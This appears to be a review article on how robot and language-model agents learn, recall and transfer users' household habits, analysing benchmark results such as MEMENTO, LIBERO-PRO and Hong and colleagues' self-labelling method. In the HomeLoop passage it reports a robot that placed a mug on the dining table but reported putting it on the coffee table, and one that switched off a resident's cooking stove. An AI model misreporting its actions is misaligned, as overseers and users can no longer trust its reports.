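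Kwon and colleagues also gave the robot five past records with each request, always including the one it needed. Some of the 201 jobs depended on what an object meant to the user, such as which cup was their favourite, and 112 depended on a routine or a preferred arrangement. Another 36 requests combined two earlier jobs.

| Model | Full explanation | One past job | Two past jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
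| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

Every model did worse when it had to rely on its records. Four undergraduates given the same five records completed all 20 of the jobs they tried, so the requests were not impossible. Nearly all of the models' drop in performance came from routines and arrangements. When asked for a particular object, they did almost as well as with a full explanation. The routines did not involve more objects or places than the other jobs, so size alone does not explain the difference.

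GPT-4o's lead should be discounted somewhat. While building the benchmark, Kwon and colleagues removed 31 jobs that GPT-4o had failed five times in a row, because the jobs might have been flawed. They did not do the same for the other models. If all 31 jobs were sound and GPT-4o had failed them again, its success rate with one past job would have been about 74%.

Kwon and colleagues interpret the scores for two past jobs as a failure to coordinate memories. For GPT-4o, the need to succeed twice is a simpler explanation for most of the drop. A model that succeeds at 85.1% of single jobs would complete both halves of a double job about 72% of the time if the halves were independent, and the observed 63.9% is not far from that given only 36 requests. GPT-4o also achieved 86.7% of the individual goals in the double jobs, compared with 88.0% in the single ones. Llama-3.1-70b does seem to have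 had trouble combining jobs, succeeding at 8.3% when the same calculation predicts about 44%. GPT-4o had the same trouble with three past jobs, succeeding at 22% when its single-job rate would predict about 62%.

### Naming the habit and using it

The most informative result in MEMENTO comes from a side experiment. Kwon and colleagues gave the models the same kind of records and requests but, instead of having them do the job, asked them to identify the personal knowledge that it required. With five records, GPT-4o identified it correctly in 98.3% of cases and Qwen-2.5-72b in 94.4%. (GPT-4o also judged the answers, which may have flattered them somewhat.)

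These figures allow a rough division of the failures. GPT-4o failed 14.9% of the jobs that relied on one record. It failed 5.0% even with a full explanation, and it misidentified the habit in 1.7%. If those failures do not overlap, about 8 percentage points remain in which GPT-4o could have named the habit and done the job, but did not apply the habit to the job. The same subtraction leaves about 18 points for Qwen-2.5-72b, which failed 32.8%.

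The agents' reasoning shows that in many failures they fell back on common sense. One user liked toys on a bench at playtime, but the agent put them on a table in the TV room. In another case, the user asked for a candle to be set up for a cosy evening. The user's routine was to put the candle on a chair first and then on a table, but the agent looked for "a suitable surface" and chose a nearby table without referring to its records.

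Common sense can also make an agent appear to remember a user's habits. When a user asked for an "afternoon refresh setup", the agent chose a jug and a cup by common sense, without consulting the user's habits, and happened to be right. GPT-5.5's 82% on placement rules is a similar case. If most users in a benchmark have conventional habits, a robot that knows only what people usually do will score as if it had learned theirs.

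Kwon and colleagues also found other errors. Sometimes the agent did not recognise that a phrase such as "my favourite cup" referred to something personal. Sometimes it searched for the relevant record and failed to find it, or recalled a routine inaccurately and carried the mistake through the later steps. The researchers give sampled cases but no counts, so it is unclear how common each error is. Some of the routines, which GPT-4o invented to fit existing tidying tasks, are also odd. One involves putting a candle on a chair before moving it to a table, which few people are likely to do habitually. Real habits may clash with common sense less often.

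Xu and colleagues blame most of the failure on acquiring the preference, but the agents in MEMENTO had been told the preference in words and still failed to apply it. MEMENTO cannot show that inference is easy, because its agents did not have to infer preferences from behaviour. MEMENTO's models were also older than the best ones Xu and colleagues tested, and newer models might use their records better.

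In both sets of experiments, much of the failure lies between inference and planning, when the model has to bring up the habit unprompted. Gemini inferred many preferences correctly when prompted to, but left them out when it planned directly. GPT-4o identified nearly every habit when asked, but left some of them out when it acted.

Text assistants have the same difficulty. In tests of *Leto* (2026), a memory system for such assistants, the material given to the assistant included the relevant preference in 84% of cases, and the assistant followed it in 64% of those. With other memory systems, the assistant followed the preferences it was given 32% to 56% of the time. In one condition of *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the assistant always had the right preference about how its user likes to be helped, but it was still hard to move the model away from its default manner.

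The way a user phrases a request affects whether the model looks for a habit. Kwon and colleagues rewrote 30 requests to refer to the habit less directly. Instead of asking for an "afternoon tea time routine", a user might mention being about to have tea and ask the robot to set things up as usual. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 90% to 73%. In a home, users would not mention many of their habits at all.

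A more explicit cue did not guarantee success either. In a small test, the user asked for a familiar arrangement but on a different piece of furniture "this time". GPT-4o completed all of the original jobs but 83% of the altered ones, sometimes failing because it used common sense instead of the user's habit. Qwen-2.5-72b completed 75% of each. This is the closest MEMENTO comes to testing whether a robot can carry a habit to a new task, and here the user tells the robot that the habit applies.

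### A sentence or a full record

If models fail because they overlook information in their records, stating the habit more clearly should help. Kwon and colleagues added a *user profile*, which stores each routine separately from the history in which the robot learned it. An entry might define a user's living-room play setup as moving the toy vehicle from the bedroom to the couch, and list the steps in order. The agents received the relevant entries along with their usual records. All the models improved, especially on routines. Stating the preference also helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

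Finding the right record more reliably did not have the same effect. In a version of the test that no longer guaranteed the right record, a better search method reduced the share of cases without it from 3.5% to 1.5%, but GPT-4o's success rate fell from 82.1% to 80.6%. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the method also retrieved more irrelevant records that resembled the request.

In another of their experiments, they replaced each record for 30 jobs with the user's original instruction, which contained everything the robot had to know. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 83% to 50%, and Qwen-2.5-72b's from 67% to 40%. A short summary that kept the instruction and the main steps worked about as well as the full record for both models, but two smaller models did noticeably worse with it. The agents evidently relied on an example of how to do the job as well as on the statement of what the user wanted.

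In Xu and colleagues' experiments, plans were much better when the recordings were removed and only a sentence was left. The most likely reason MEMENTO's results differ is that it sends the robot back to the same scene to reach the same goal, so the old steps still work and copying them helps. In Xu and colleagues' main test, the scene is different, and a plan copied from a recording can send the robot to furniture that is no longer there.

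## Why a habit shown in one room is missed in another

A robot that learns a rule from the recordings, instead of copying a plan, can still fail to apply a habit in another room if the rule depends on the first room. Suppose it watches a user wash and cut fruit in a kitchen with green tiles. The tiles are in view every time, so the robot can predict the washing equally well from the fruit or from the tiles. The table compares the two rules it might learn. The apple and the pear are demonstrations, and the peach is a test.

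| Kitchen | Fruit | What the user does | Fruit rule: wash fruit before cutting it | Tile rule: wash food before cutting it if the tiles are green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green tiles | apple | wash, cut | wash, cut | wash, cut |
| Green tiles | pear | wash, cut | wash, cut | wash, cut |
| Green tiles | peach | wash, cut | wash, cut | wash, cut |
| White tiles | peach | wash, cut | wash, cut | cut |

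For fruit, the two rules give different answers only in the white kitchen, so a hundred demonstrations with fruit in the green kitchen would favour neither. A single demonstration with fruit in the white kitchen would show which rule the user follows. Watching the user cut a loaf of bread in the green kitchen would also show this, because only the tile rule predicts that the user will wash the bread.

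Without such evidence, the robot relies on whichever cue its training makes easier to use. In video, the tiles may fill much of every frame, while the washing lasts a few seconds. A language model that has already learned that people wash fruit might rely on the washing instead.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, is prone to this kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, it fails to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered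 has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input of several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they displayed the last move as a number on the screen. The policy that received the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than a policy without it, but it played worse. They also cite driving experiments by Wang et al. in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

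A robot that scores well on unseen recordings from the same kitchen may therefore still have learned the wrong rule. A running tap is the household equivalent of the brake light. A robot might learn that the user washes fruit whenever the tap is on, and then never turn on the tap. The green tiles are a simpler case, since washing doesn't cause them and they mislead the robot only because they never change.

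De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy that can work from any subset of the available features. If X is the list of features and G is a matching list of ones and zeros, the policy is

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means the network multiplies each feature by its 1 or 0, which removes the features marked 0. With three features, such as fruit, green tiles and a sink on the left, there are 2³ = 8 possible subsets. The system then finds situations where the subsets lead to different actions and asks the expert what to do there. Alternatively, it tries the subsets and keeps the one that earns the most reward.

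In the kitchen, one question about fruit in a white-tiled room would rule out the tiles. But the method assumes the robot already has a sensible list of features, which a camera image doesn't provide.

A robot can still learn the wrong cause when it learns an explicit reward function. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's comparisons reflected the wrong causes, even with many comparisons. A robot could just as easily put a positive weight on green tiles as on clean fruit.

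Some researchers blame such failures on the difference between the situations in training and those the robot meets later, and do not regard causal confusion as a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each version of the problem has so far required either its own fix or going back to the expert, which is expensive, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

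### Robots that go by an object's place

Recent tests of vision-language-action models suggest that robots rely partly on where objects usually are in a room. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues gradually moved objects away from their usual places. Two of the three models failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units away, and the third, π0.5, failed at roughly twice that distance.

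Their results for changed tasks need a correction. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, report that the released LIBERO-PRO code gave the robot the original instruction while scoring it on the new task. The same fault affected the tests with reworded instructions, but not those in which only the objects moved. Chen and colleagues fixed the code and tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. These are the average success rates over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

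| Change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Objects look different | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | 27% | 1% |
| Task changes | 26% | 20% |

With the correct instruction, the models no longer fail every changed task, but they still fail most. Their performance also still collapses when objects move.

To find out what the robot did when it failed, Chen and colleagues classified 381 runs of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a task from its training data or combined parts of several. It adapted to the change, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without any recognisable plan in the remaining 4%.

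π0.5 used the robot's cameras to guide the gripper rather than blindly repeating movements, but it chose which object to pick up by roughly where the object stood. When the researchers moved the target object by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they made the target and another object trade places, it mostly kept going to the target's old place. In all nine runs where they put the wrong object in the target's place and then shifted it by 10 cm, the robot tracked the wrong object and picked it up.

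Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that moving objects often hurts a robot's performance more than changing the decor. One of the better models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97% of runs under the original conditions, 92% with new background textures and 77% with a new object layout. Several models did almost as well as before when extra objects cluttered the scene, but much worse when the target had moved. The original OpenVLA, however, fell from 77% to 25% when the background changed. Still, many of these policies would probably rely more on the sink's position than on the tiles.

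The layout tests in the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) explains that LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, whereas LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distractors. This difference probably explains why the losses are smaller in LIBERO-Plus.

Newer models do better overall but still struggle when the layout changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes and 58.4% for layout alone. Moving the camera can cause even larger losses, which matters in a home, where the robot may see a counter from a new height or angle. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 21 percentage points when the layout changed and 79 when the camera moved.

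*StellaVLA* (2026) is closer to the problem of learning from a user, because its policy receives a demonstration of the task as part of its input. It beat a comparable policy by 23.5 points when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 point when the layout changed. According to the paper, the demonstration still describes the right steps after a layout change, but its positions no longer match the scene.

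### Why repeating the demonstration is not enough

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to what the training rewards. Their mathematics concerns the particular way these models generate movements, but the idea is simpler. A policy trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the expert's average action a for each scene s and instruction ℓ, written E[a | s, ℓ]. If the demonstrations for each instruction all look much alike, then

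E[a | s, ℓ] ≈ E[a | ℓ]

A policy that relies on the instruction and barely considers the scene then loses almost nothing in training. Similarly, if the user does the same thing every time the tiles are in view, a policy gains nothing by also checking for fruit.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not change this. When Chen and colleagues went from a quarter of the original demonstrations to all of them, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below normal. Varying the layout worked much better. A real robot arm they trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with the object in new positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30. It succeeded in 35 when each training step also paired demonstrations of the same instruction in different layouts.

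The robot also has to be able to see what differs between scenes. In one attempt, researchers mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The robot could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the images didn't give it enough information to tell the scenes apart.

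Chen and colleagues needed scenes in which the same instruction called for different movements. To teach a robot a habit, a user would need to demonstrate it in different surroundings and also demonstrate, in the usual surroundings, some jobs to which the habit doesn't apply. Even in a single kitchen, moving the chopping board to the other side of the sink might stop the robot from relying on the board's position.

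### The same habit in the same room and in a new one

These experiments involve general skill, and none of the robots had to learn a user's habits. *Inferring the Unspoken* includes a more direct test, in which Xu and colleagues compared how often models named the right preference in two settings. In one, the demonstrations and the test shared a room and its objects. In the other, they had only the preference in common. These are the results for ordering preferences, such as cleaning up after cooking:

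| Model | Input | Same room | New room | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 68.2% | 52.1% | 16.1 | 24% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 33.1% | 24.9% | 8.3 | 25% |
| EILEV | Video | 37.5% | 32.7% | 4.8 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 86.4% | 76.5% | 9.9 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 86.9% | 78.0% | 8.9 | 10% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the video models had partly associated the preference with the room's textures and layout. Gemini's results fit this explanation well. Its accuracy fell by nearly twice as many points as GPT-5.5's, and it lost more than twice as large a share of its original accuracy.

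The text models also lost accuracy, although they never saw the textures, so something else must have caused their losses. It may have been the names of the objects and furniture, which also change from one home to another. GPT-5.5, a text model, made about two thirds more errors in new rooms than in familiar ones (22% against 13%), a larger relative increase than Gemini's, which was about 50%.

EILEV's results do not fit easily with Xu and colleagues' account. EILEV worked from video but lost the fewest points of any model, and about the same share of its accuracy as DeepSeek. It also started from a low score, so it had less to lose. One way to allow for this is to subtract each model's score without recordings, assuming that score would be the same in familiar and new rooms. By this measure, EILEV lost 13% of the accuracy it had gained from the recordings, the same as GPT-5.5, while Gemini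 lost 30%. GPT-4V, an older video model, fell only from 39.4% to 37.5% in an earlier version of the test.

Placement preferences, such as keeping fruit on the table, carried over to new rooms much better. Gemini lost 2.6 points and GPT-5.5 lost 2.5, while LLaVA-NeXT improved slightly. EILEV lost 8.6 points, which fits the idea that it had tied these preferences to the original room.

Xu and colleagues attribute the general stability to common sense about where things go. That explanation is less convincing for Gemini than for GPT-5.5, because about half of Gemini's accuracy came from watching the user, and it could still use that information somewhere new. A placement rule may be easier to carry over than an ordering rule because a single image of fruit on a table shows it, while the model has to follow the whole video to learn an order.

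The test compares models that read an account of the user's actions with models that watched video of them. Every model had to state the user's preference by choosing it from a list, so the test also has less to do with putting preferences into words than Xu and colleagues suggest. They argue that a stated preference carries over to new rooms, while direct imitation stays tied to the old one. GPT-5.5 also accepts video, so researchers could run it on both kinds of input and see how much of the difference remains.

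Xu and colleagues also report that the video models succeeded on largely different cases in the two settings, and take this as a sign that what a model learned held only in the original room. This cannot be true of Gemini across all the ordering cases. If it got 68% right in the original room and 52% in new rooms, it must have got at least 20% right in both, which is nearly two fifths of its successes in new rooms. A weaker model could succeed on different cases simply because its answers are unreliable. Running the same-room test twice would show how much the successes vary when nothing has changed.

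### Robots with no habits to learn also do worse

A robot can do worse in a new home even if it has learned nothing in the old one. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated house in which a language model controls a robot and devices such as the stove and the door locks. The model must handle 20 situations, including a smoke alarm, a resident's fall and a request to find some glasses. It gets no demonstrations, and the tasks do not depend on any one user's habits.

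Researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in the main house and ten others. To make sure the tasks were possible, they used only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Gemma passed 42.0% of them. It would have passed 60.3% if it had done as well on each task as it did in the main house. It failed 40 combinations whose task it had passed in the main house, and passed 8 whose task it had failed there. Random variation probably explains little of the difference, since two runs in the main house had the same result on 19 of the 20 tasks.

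Gemma had not trained in the main house, so it could not have learned to associate a habit with that house's furniture. In some cases the new home was harder. In one, the robot searched a dark office for a mug and ran its object detector 31 times before turning on the light. It then put the mug on the dining table but reported putting it on the coffee table. In other cases the robot acted differently. It left a resident's cooking alone in the main house but switched off the stove in seven of the eight other homes where ElMallah and colleagues tested this.

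Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Splat2Act*, studied a robot that did train for a particular room, though only to pick things up. Their system turns a phone scan of a building into a simulation, generates demonstrations there and uses them to fine-tune π0.5. They trained two policies to pick up a pill bottle, a tin of Spam and a tin of soup in an office. One had first practised with hundreds of other objects in the same office, and the other had practised with them across 101 scanned scenes. They then tested both policies on a real robot in the office and on two tables in a lab that the policies had never seen:

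| Earlier practice | Office | Lab, black table | Lab, yellow table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the office | 63.9% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| In 101 scenes | 58.3% | 22.2% | 27.8% |

Ye and colleagues compare the lab results with scores from the simulated office, 62.5% and 47.5%. The real office is a fairer baseline, because the lab tests also used a real robot. Each lab figure comes from 18 trials. The two policies differ by only two successes on the black table, and their order reverses on the yellow one, so these results can't show which policy works better in a new room. The overall drop is clearer, with the policies succeeding in 23 and 21 of 36 trials in the office but 10 and 9 of 36 in the lab, counting both tables.

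The objects were the same in both places and there was no preference to follow, but the robot had trouble picking things up in an unfamiliar setting. If the same robot also had to remember that its user wants the soup on the top shelf, it would often fail in the lab before it could act on that preference. An observer who only counted how often the soup reached the top shelf might wrongly conclude that the robot had forgotten the habit.

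A robot can also follow a preference less well in a new layout even when it doesn't have to infer that preference, as Li and colleagues' π0.5 policy did. To measure how much of a drop comes from having to infer the preference, researchers would have to test the robot in the old room and in a new one, both with the preference supplied and without it. Suppose a robot that is told the preference follows it in 90% of runs in the old room and 70% in the new one, while a robot that has to infer it from demonstrations manages 80% and 45%. The rate falls by 20 points in the first case and 35 in the second, so about 15 of the 35 points come from having to infer the preference.

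Xu and colleagues compared supplied and inferred preferences in this way, but they did not report the comparison for the same-room setting.

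## Why training on a new task weakens a learned preference

A robot can learn a preference, carry it over to a new task, and then lose it when engineers train it to do that task better. Hong and colleagues observed this in simulation with two preferences: where to put an object down and how high up to grasp it. On tasks with new objects, their policy followed the requested style in 80% of runs for placement and 88% for grasp height, but completed only 67% and 85% of the tasks. They then fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations of each new task. Afterward, it followed the requested style in 52% and 50% of runs, about the rate expected by chance with two styles.

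The new demonstrations contained both styles in equal numbers and lacked only style labels. When Hong and colleagues had the robot label the demonstrations itself before training on them, it still followed the request in 83% and 90% of runs.

This problem could occur whenever a manufacturer updates a household robot. Suppose a family's robot has learned to hold glasses near the base when asked. The manufacturer then uses demonstrations from other homes to train it to load a new kind of dishwasher. The robot may load the dishwasher well but no longer hold glasses near the base when asked.

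### What training without labels rewards

A policy learns from demonstrations by reducing the difference between the movements it predicts and the ones in the recordings. Hong and colleagues measure this by the average absolute difference. Suppose half the demonstrations grasp a cup at 25% of its height and the other half at 75%. If the policy predicts a height h without knowing which style is coming, its average error is

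½ |h − 25| + ½ |h − 75|

This error is 25 for any h from 25 to 75, and more outside that range. A policy that receives the command "grasp low" or "grasp high" with each demonstration can predict the right height every time, reducing the error to zero. Training on labelled demonstrations therefore strongly favors policies that use the command.

If the prompt is only "pick up the cup and place it on the plate", it doesn't tell the policy how to grasp the cup. Training still changes the network's weights, including those that connected the words "grasp low" with a low grasp, and the error formula doesn't penalise breaking that connection. The policy can also do fairly well by continuing whatever movement has begun, since the camera images soon show where the arm is heading.

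Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a formal version of this argument for ordinary instructions. For a scene v, an instruction ℓ and an action a, they write

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene, and H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the action. The difference, I, is how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals. If every scene in the training data has only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so I must also be zero and the policy can learn to ignore the instruction.

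The same reasoning applies to a preference command when the scene and the task are fixed. With two equally common styles, the quantities are:

| Demonstrations of the new task | Uncertainty about the command | Uncertainty after seeing the movement | Information connecting them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

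Lian and colleagues tested how much a policy needs its instructions by training one without them. In three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, each scene has a single task, and this policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of runs, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a policy that received instructions. In the fourth group, several tasks share a scene, and the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

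One proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective that favours actions from which a model can infer the instruction. It raised the success rate on a separate set of simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. But it needs an instruction in the data, so it could not by itself restore a preference command missing from the new demonstrations.

### The same loss with ordinary instructions

Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, studied a similar loss on a real two-armed robot. Before any fine-tuning, π0.5 usually reached for the object they named, but it could not grasp anything, probably because the robot's grippers and cameras differed from those in its original training. They fine-tuned it on 30 demonstrations of picking up a cube, then tested it on other objects and on a pick-and-place job that the demonstrations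 did not include:

| Fine-tuning data | New objects: reached for the right one | Pick-and-place: reached for the right object | Pick-and-place: moved to the right container | Pick-and-place: succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| 30 demonstrations with a green cube | 40% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| 15 with a green cube, 15 with a red one | 50% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| The same 30, plus π0.5's own pick-and-place attempts | 55% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

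The policy could learn the movement without using the words when there was only one instruction, but it needed them to know which cube to pick up when both cubes were on the table and there were two possible instructions. The two instructions helped less when Garg and colleagues put only one cube in each scene, and the policy reached for the right object in 45% of the new-object trials and 55% of the pick-and-place trials. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a 10-point difference is only two trials, but the improvement in pick-and-place from adding π0.5's own attempts is too large to be chance.

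None of those attempts grasped an object. But 94% of the attempted grasps were aimed at the object named in the instruction, so the attempts still paired the right words with roughly the right movement. That seems to have been enough to preserve the connection, while the cube demonstrations taught the policy how to grasp.

Engineers can easily miss the damage if they test only the task they trained the robot on. In *Breaking Lock-In* (2026), Huang, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned policies on 80 to 100 demonstrations of one instruction, such as "put green mug on plate", then asked for a different object or location in the same kind of scene. One method they tested, RETAIN, blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to reduce forgetting. Across seven tasks, it succeeded in 131 of 140 trials with the trained instruction but only 12 of 140 with a new one.

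Huang and colleagues raised the second figure to 106 with two changes. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes from the original weights in the part of the network that processes images. When the robot ran, they computed its movement twice, once for the trained instruction and once for the new one, and exaggerated the difference. Without this exaggeration, the policy failed all 80 trials in which the new instruction pointed to a different location.

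A version of this method might also strengthen a weakened preference by contrasting "grasp low" with "grasp high", but Huang and colleagues did not try it with preferences. It would have no effect if the policy already made exactly the same movement for both commands.

### Having the robot label its own demonstrations

Hong and colleagues' method, Self-Labeled Preference Transfer, restores the missing labels in two stages. The first stage uses tasks that already have labelled demonstrations. One vision-language network learns both to follow a stated preference and to recognise which preference a recording shows. To follow a preference, it receives an instruction and a fixed phrase such as "Preference: grasp low". To recognise one, it receives three camera frames from the recording, the arm's position and orientation in each, and a question such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?"

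The two skills train together on the combined loss

L_A = L_act + λ L_inf

L_act is the average absolute error in the movements. L_inf is the cross-entropy of the answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. L_inf is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 0.69 for a guess at 0.5. The weight λ is 0.5.

In the second stage, the engineers freeze a copy of the network and have it label each demonstration of the new task. They then fine-tune another copy on those demonstrations, adding the inferred label to each instruction. The loss is now only the movement error:

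L_B = L_act, with the inferred preference in the prompt

The labels never change during this stage, so the recogniser cannot get worse along with the policy. When the robot is working, the user states a preference and only the policy runs. The policy takes a phrase that the user can read, rather than a learned vector as some policies do.

Hong and colleagues tested five preferences separately in simulation. For each, they trained on eight tasks with 100 demonstrations per style, then fine-tuned on one task with a new combination of object and container. In the table, "plain" means a policy that learned from the same labelled tasks, without the recognition training, and then fine-tuned on the new task without labels:

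| Preference | Labels correct | Following, plain | Following, self-labelled | Success, plain | Success, self-labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp low or high | 100% | 59% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Release low or high | 100% | 53% | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| Pass an obstacle closely or widely | 92% | 57% | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Grasp from the side or the top | 100% | 61% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
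| Place in the centre or a corner | 90% | 67% | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Average | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

Self-labelling improved preference following on all five with little loss of task success. The recogniser labelled every release-height demonstration correctly, but the policy followed that preference in only 81% of runs. The remaining errors therefore came from how the policy acted on the command.

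### What the controls rule out

It is possible that any extra text in the prompt would have helped, or that the first stage alone made the difference. To check, Hong and colleagues took the same first-stage network and fine-tuned it in several ways on two of the new tasks:

| Fine-tuning on the new task | Placement: success | Placement: following | Grasp height: success | Grasp height: following |
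| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| No labels | 69% | 52% | 95% | 50% |
| Shuffled labels | 66% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Labels from a general vision-language model | 70% | 60% | 93% | 50% |
| Labels from the robot's recogniser | 86% | 83% | 95% | 90% |
| Correct labels, only 10 demonstrations | 81% | 75% | 91% | 86% |
| Correct labels, all 100 demonstrations | 84% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

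The text labels help only when they match the movement. Shuffling them keeps the same number of each but assigns them to demonstrations at random, so "grasp low" goes with a high grasp about half the time. A policy trained on shuffled labels gains nothing from using the command, and it followed the preference about as often as chance. The general model's labels were 59% correct for placement and 51% correct for grasp height, and policies trained on them followed the preference 60% and 50% of the time.

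For placement, reliable labels also seem to have helped with the task itself. Without them, the same object went to two different places in the demonstrations for no apparent reason, and fine-tuning barely raised the policy's success rate above its initial 67%. However, the plain policy in the earlier comparison reached 80% on the same task without labels, so conflicting demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation.

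The grasp-height results show roughly how much the figures in this table vary by chance. The recogniser labelled every grasp-height demonstration correctly, so the policy trained on its labels and the policy trained on the correct labels had identical data. They also had the same starting weights and training schedule, yet one followed the preference in 90% of runs and the other in 96%. A six-point difference elsewhere in the table may therefore be due to chance. The 15-point gap for placement is more likely to come from the one label in ten that the recogniser got wrong.

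Ten correctly labelled demonstrations did nearly as well as a hundred that the robot labelled itself. An engineer could label ten recordings in a few minutes, so the recogniser saves little work for a single new task. It would save much more for a manufacturer with hundreds of tasks, or with existing recordings that nobody has time to go through.

Hong and colleagues also tested two preferences at once, release height and placement, which gave four possible commands. The self-labelled policy followed both preferences in 93.8% of runs, and in 88.8% of runs it also completed the task. The policy fine-tuned without labels followed both in 42.5% of runs, well above the 25% expected by chance, so plain fine-tuning does not always erase a preference completely. All four combinations were in the training data, so this test was easier than the one Li and colleagues gave π0.5, which had learned its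 two preferences separately.

*FineVLA* (2026) provides evidence that matching words to movements matters. Its experiments mixed ordinary instructions with descriptions of how the robot performed each demonstration. Compared with training on ordinary instructions alone, this improved a real robot's instruction following from 60% to 78% for the direction of approach and from 24% to 47% for an object's pose, but only from 60% to 64% for the choice of arm.

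### From air hockey to billiards

The simulated tests changed the objects, but the task was always to pick something up and put it somewhere. On a real robot arm, Hong and colleagues also changed the kind of task. One policy had learned to carry objects past an obstacle on a near or far path, and was then trained to push a bowl past one. Another had learned direct and bank shots in air hockey, and was then trained to play billiards. Each new task had 100 unlabeled demonstrations, half in each style.

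| New task | Following, plain | Following, self-labelled | Success, plain | Success, self-labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a bowl | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Billiards | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

These results are among the most direct on transferring a named preference between different kinds of task. After plain fine-tuning, the robots pushed the bowl and played billiards well but followed the requested preference about half the time, as if they had never learned it.

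The preferences in these tests have nearly the same physical meaning in both tasks. A wide path around an obstacle looks wide whether the robot carries an object or pushes it, and a bank shot bounces off the side of an air hockey table much as it does off a billiard cushion. "Wash fruit before cutting it" is harder to recognise across tasks because the same habit can involve different steps, tools and objects. In the experiment, the robot transfers its ability to recognise and obey a command, but the user still has to give the command for each job.

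### Learning preferences along with ordinary tasks

Li and colleagues built LIBERO-PeRM to study preferences on a larger scale. It has 312 simulated tasks, each combining a job in a particular scene with zero or more preferences. Of its 37 single preferences, eight concern the arm's movement, 14 the handling of objects and 15 the user's tastes.

They first tested six policies that had no training on preferences. The last three columns give the preference score, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a failed task as 0:

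| Policy | Success with no preference | Movement | Handling | User's tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 24.4 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2% | 7.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3% | 20.7 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| π0-fast | 86.9% | 27.6 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| UniVLA | 80.8% | 10.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0% | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

(The overall preference scores that Li and colleagues print for four of these policies are higher than the same policies' scores on all three types. An average cannot be, so the table omits them.)

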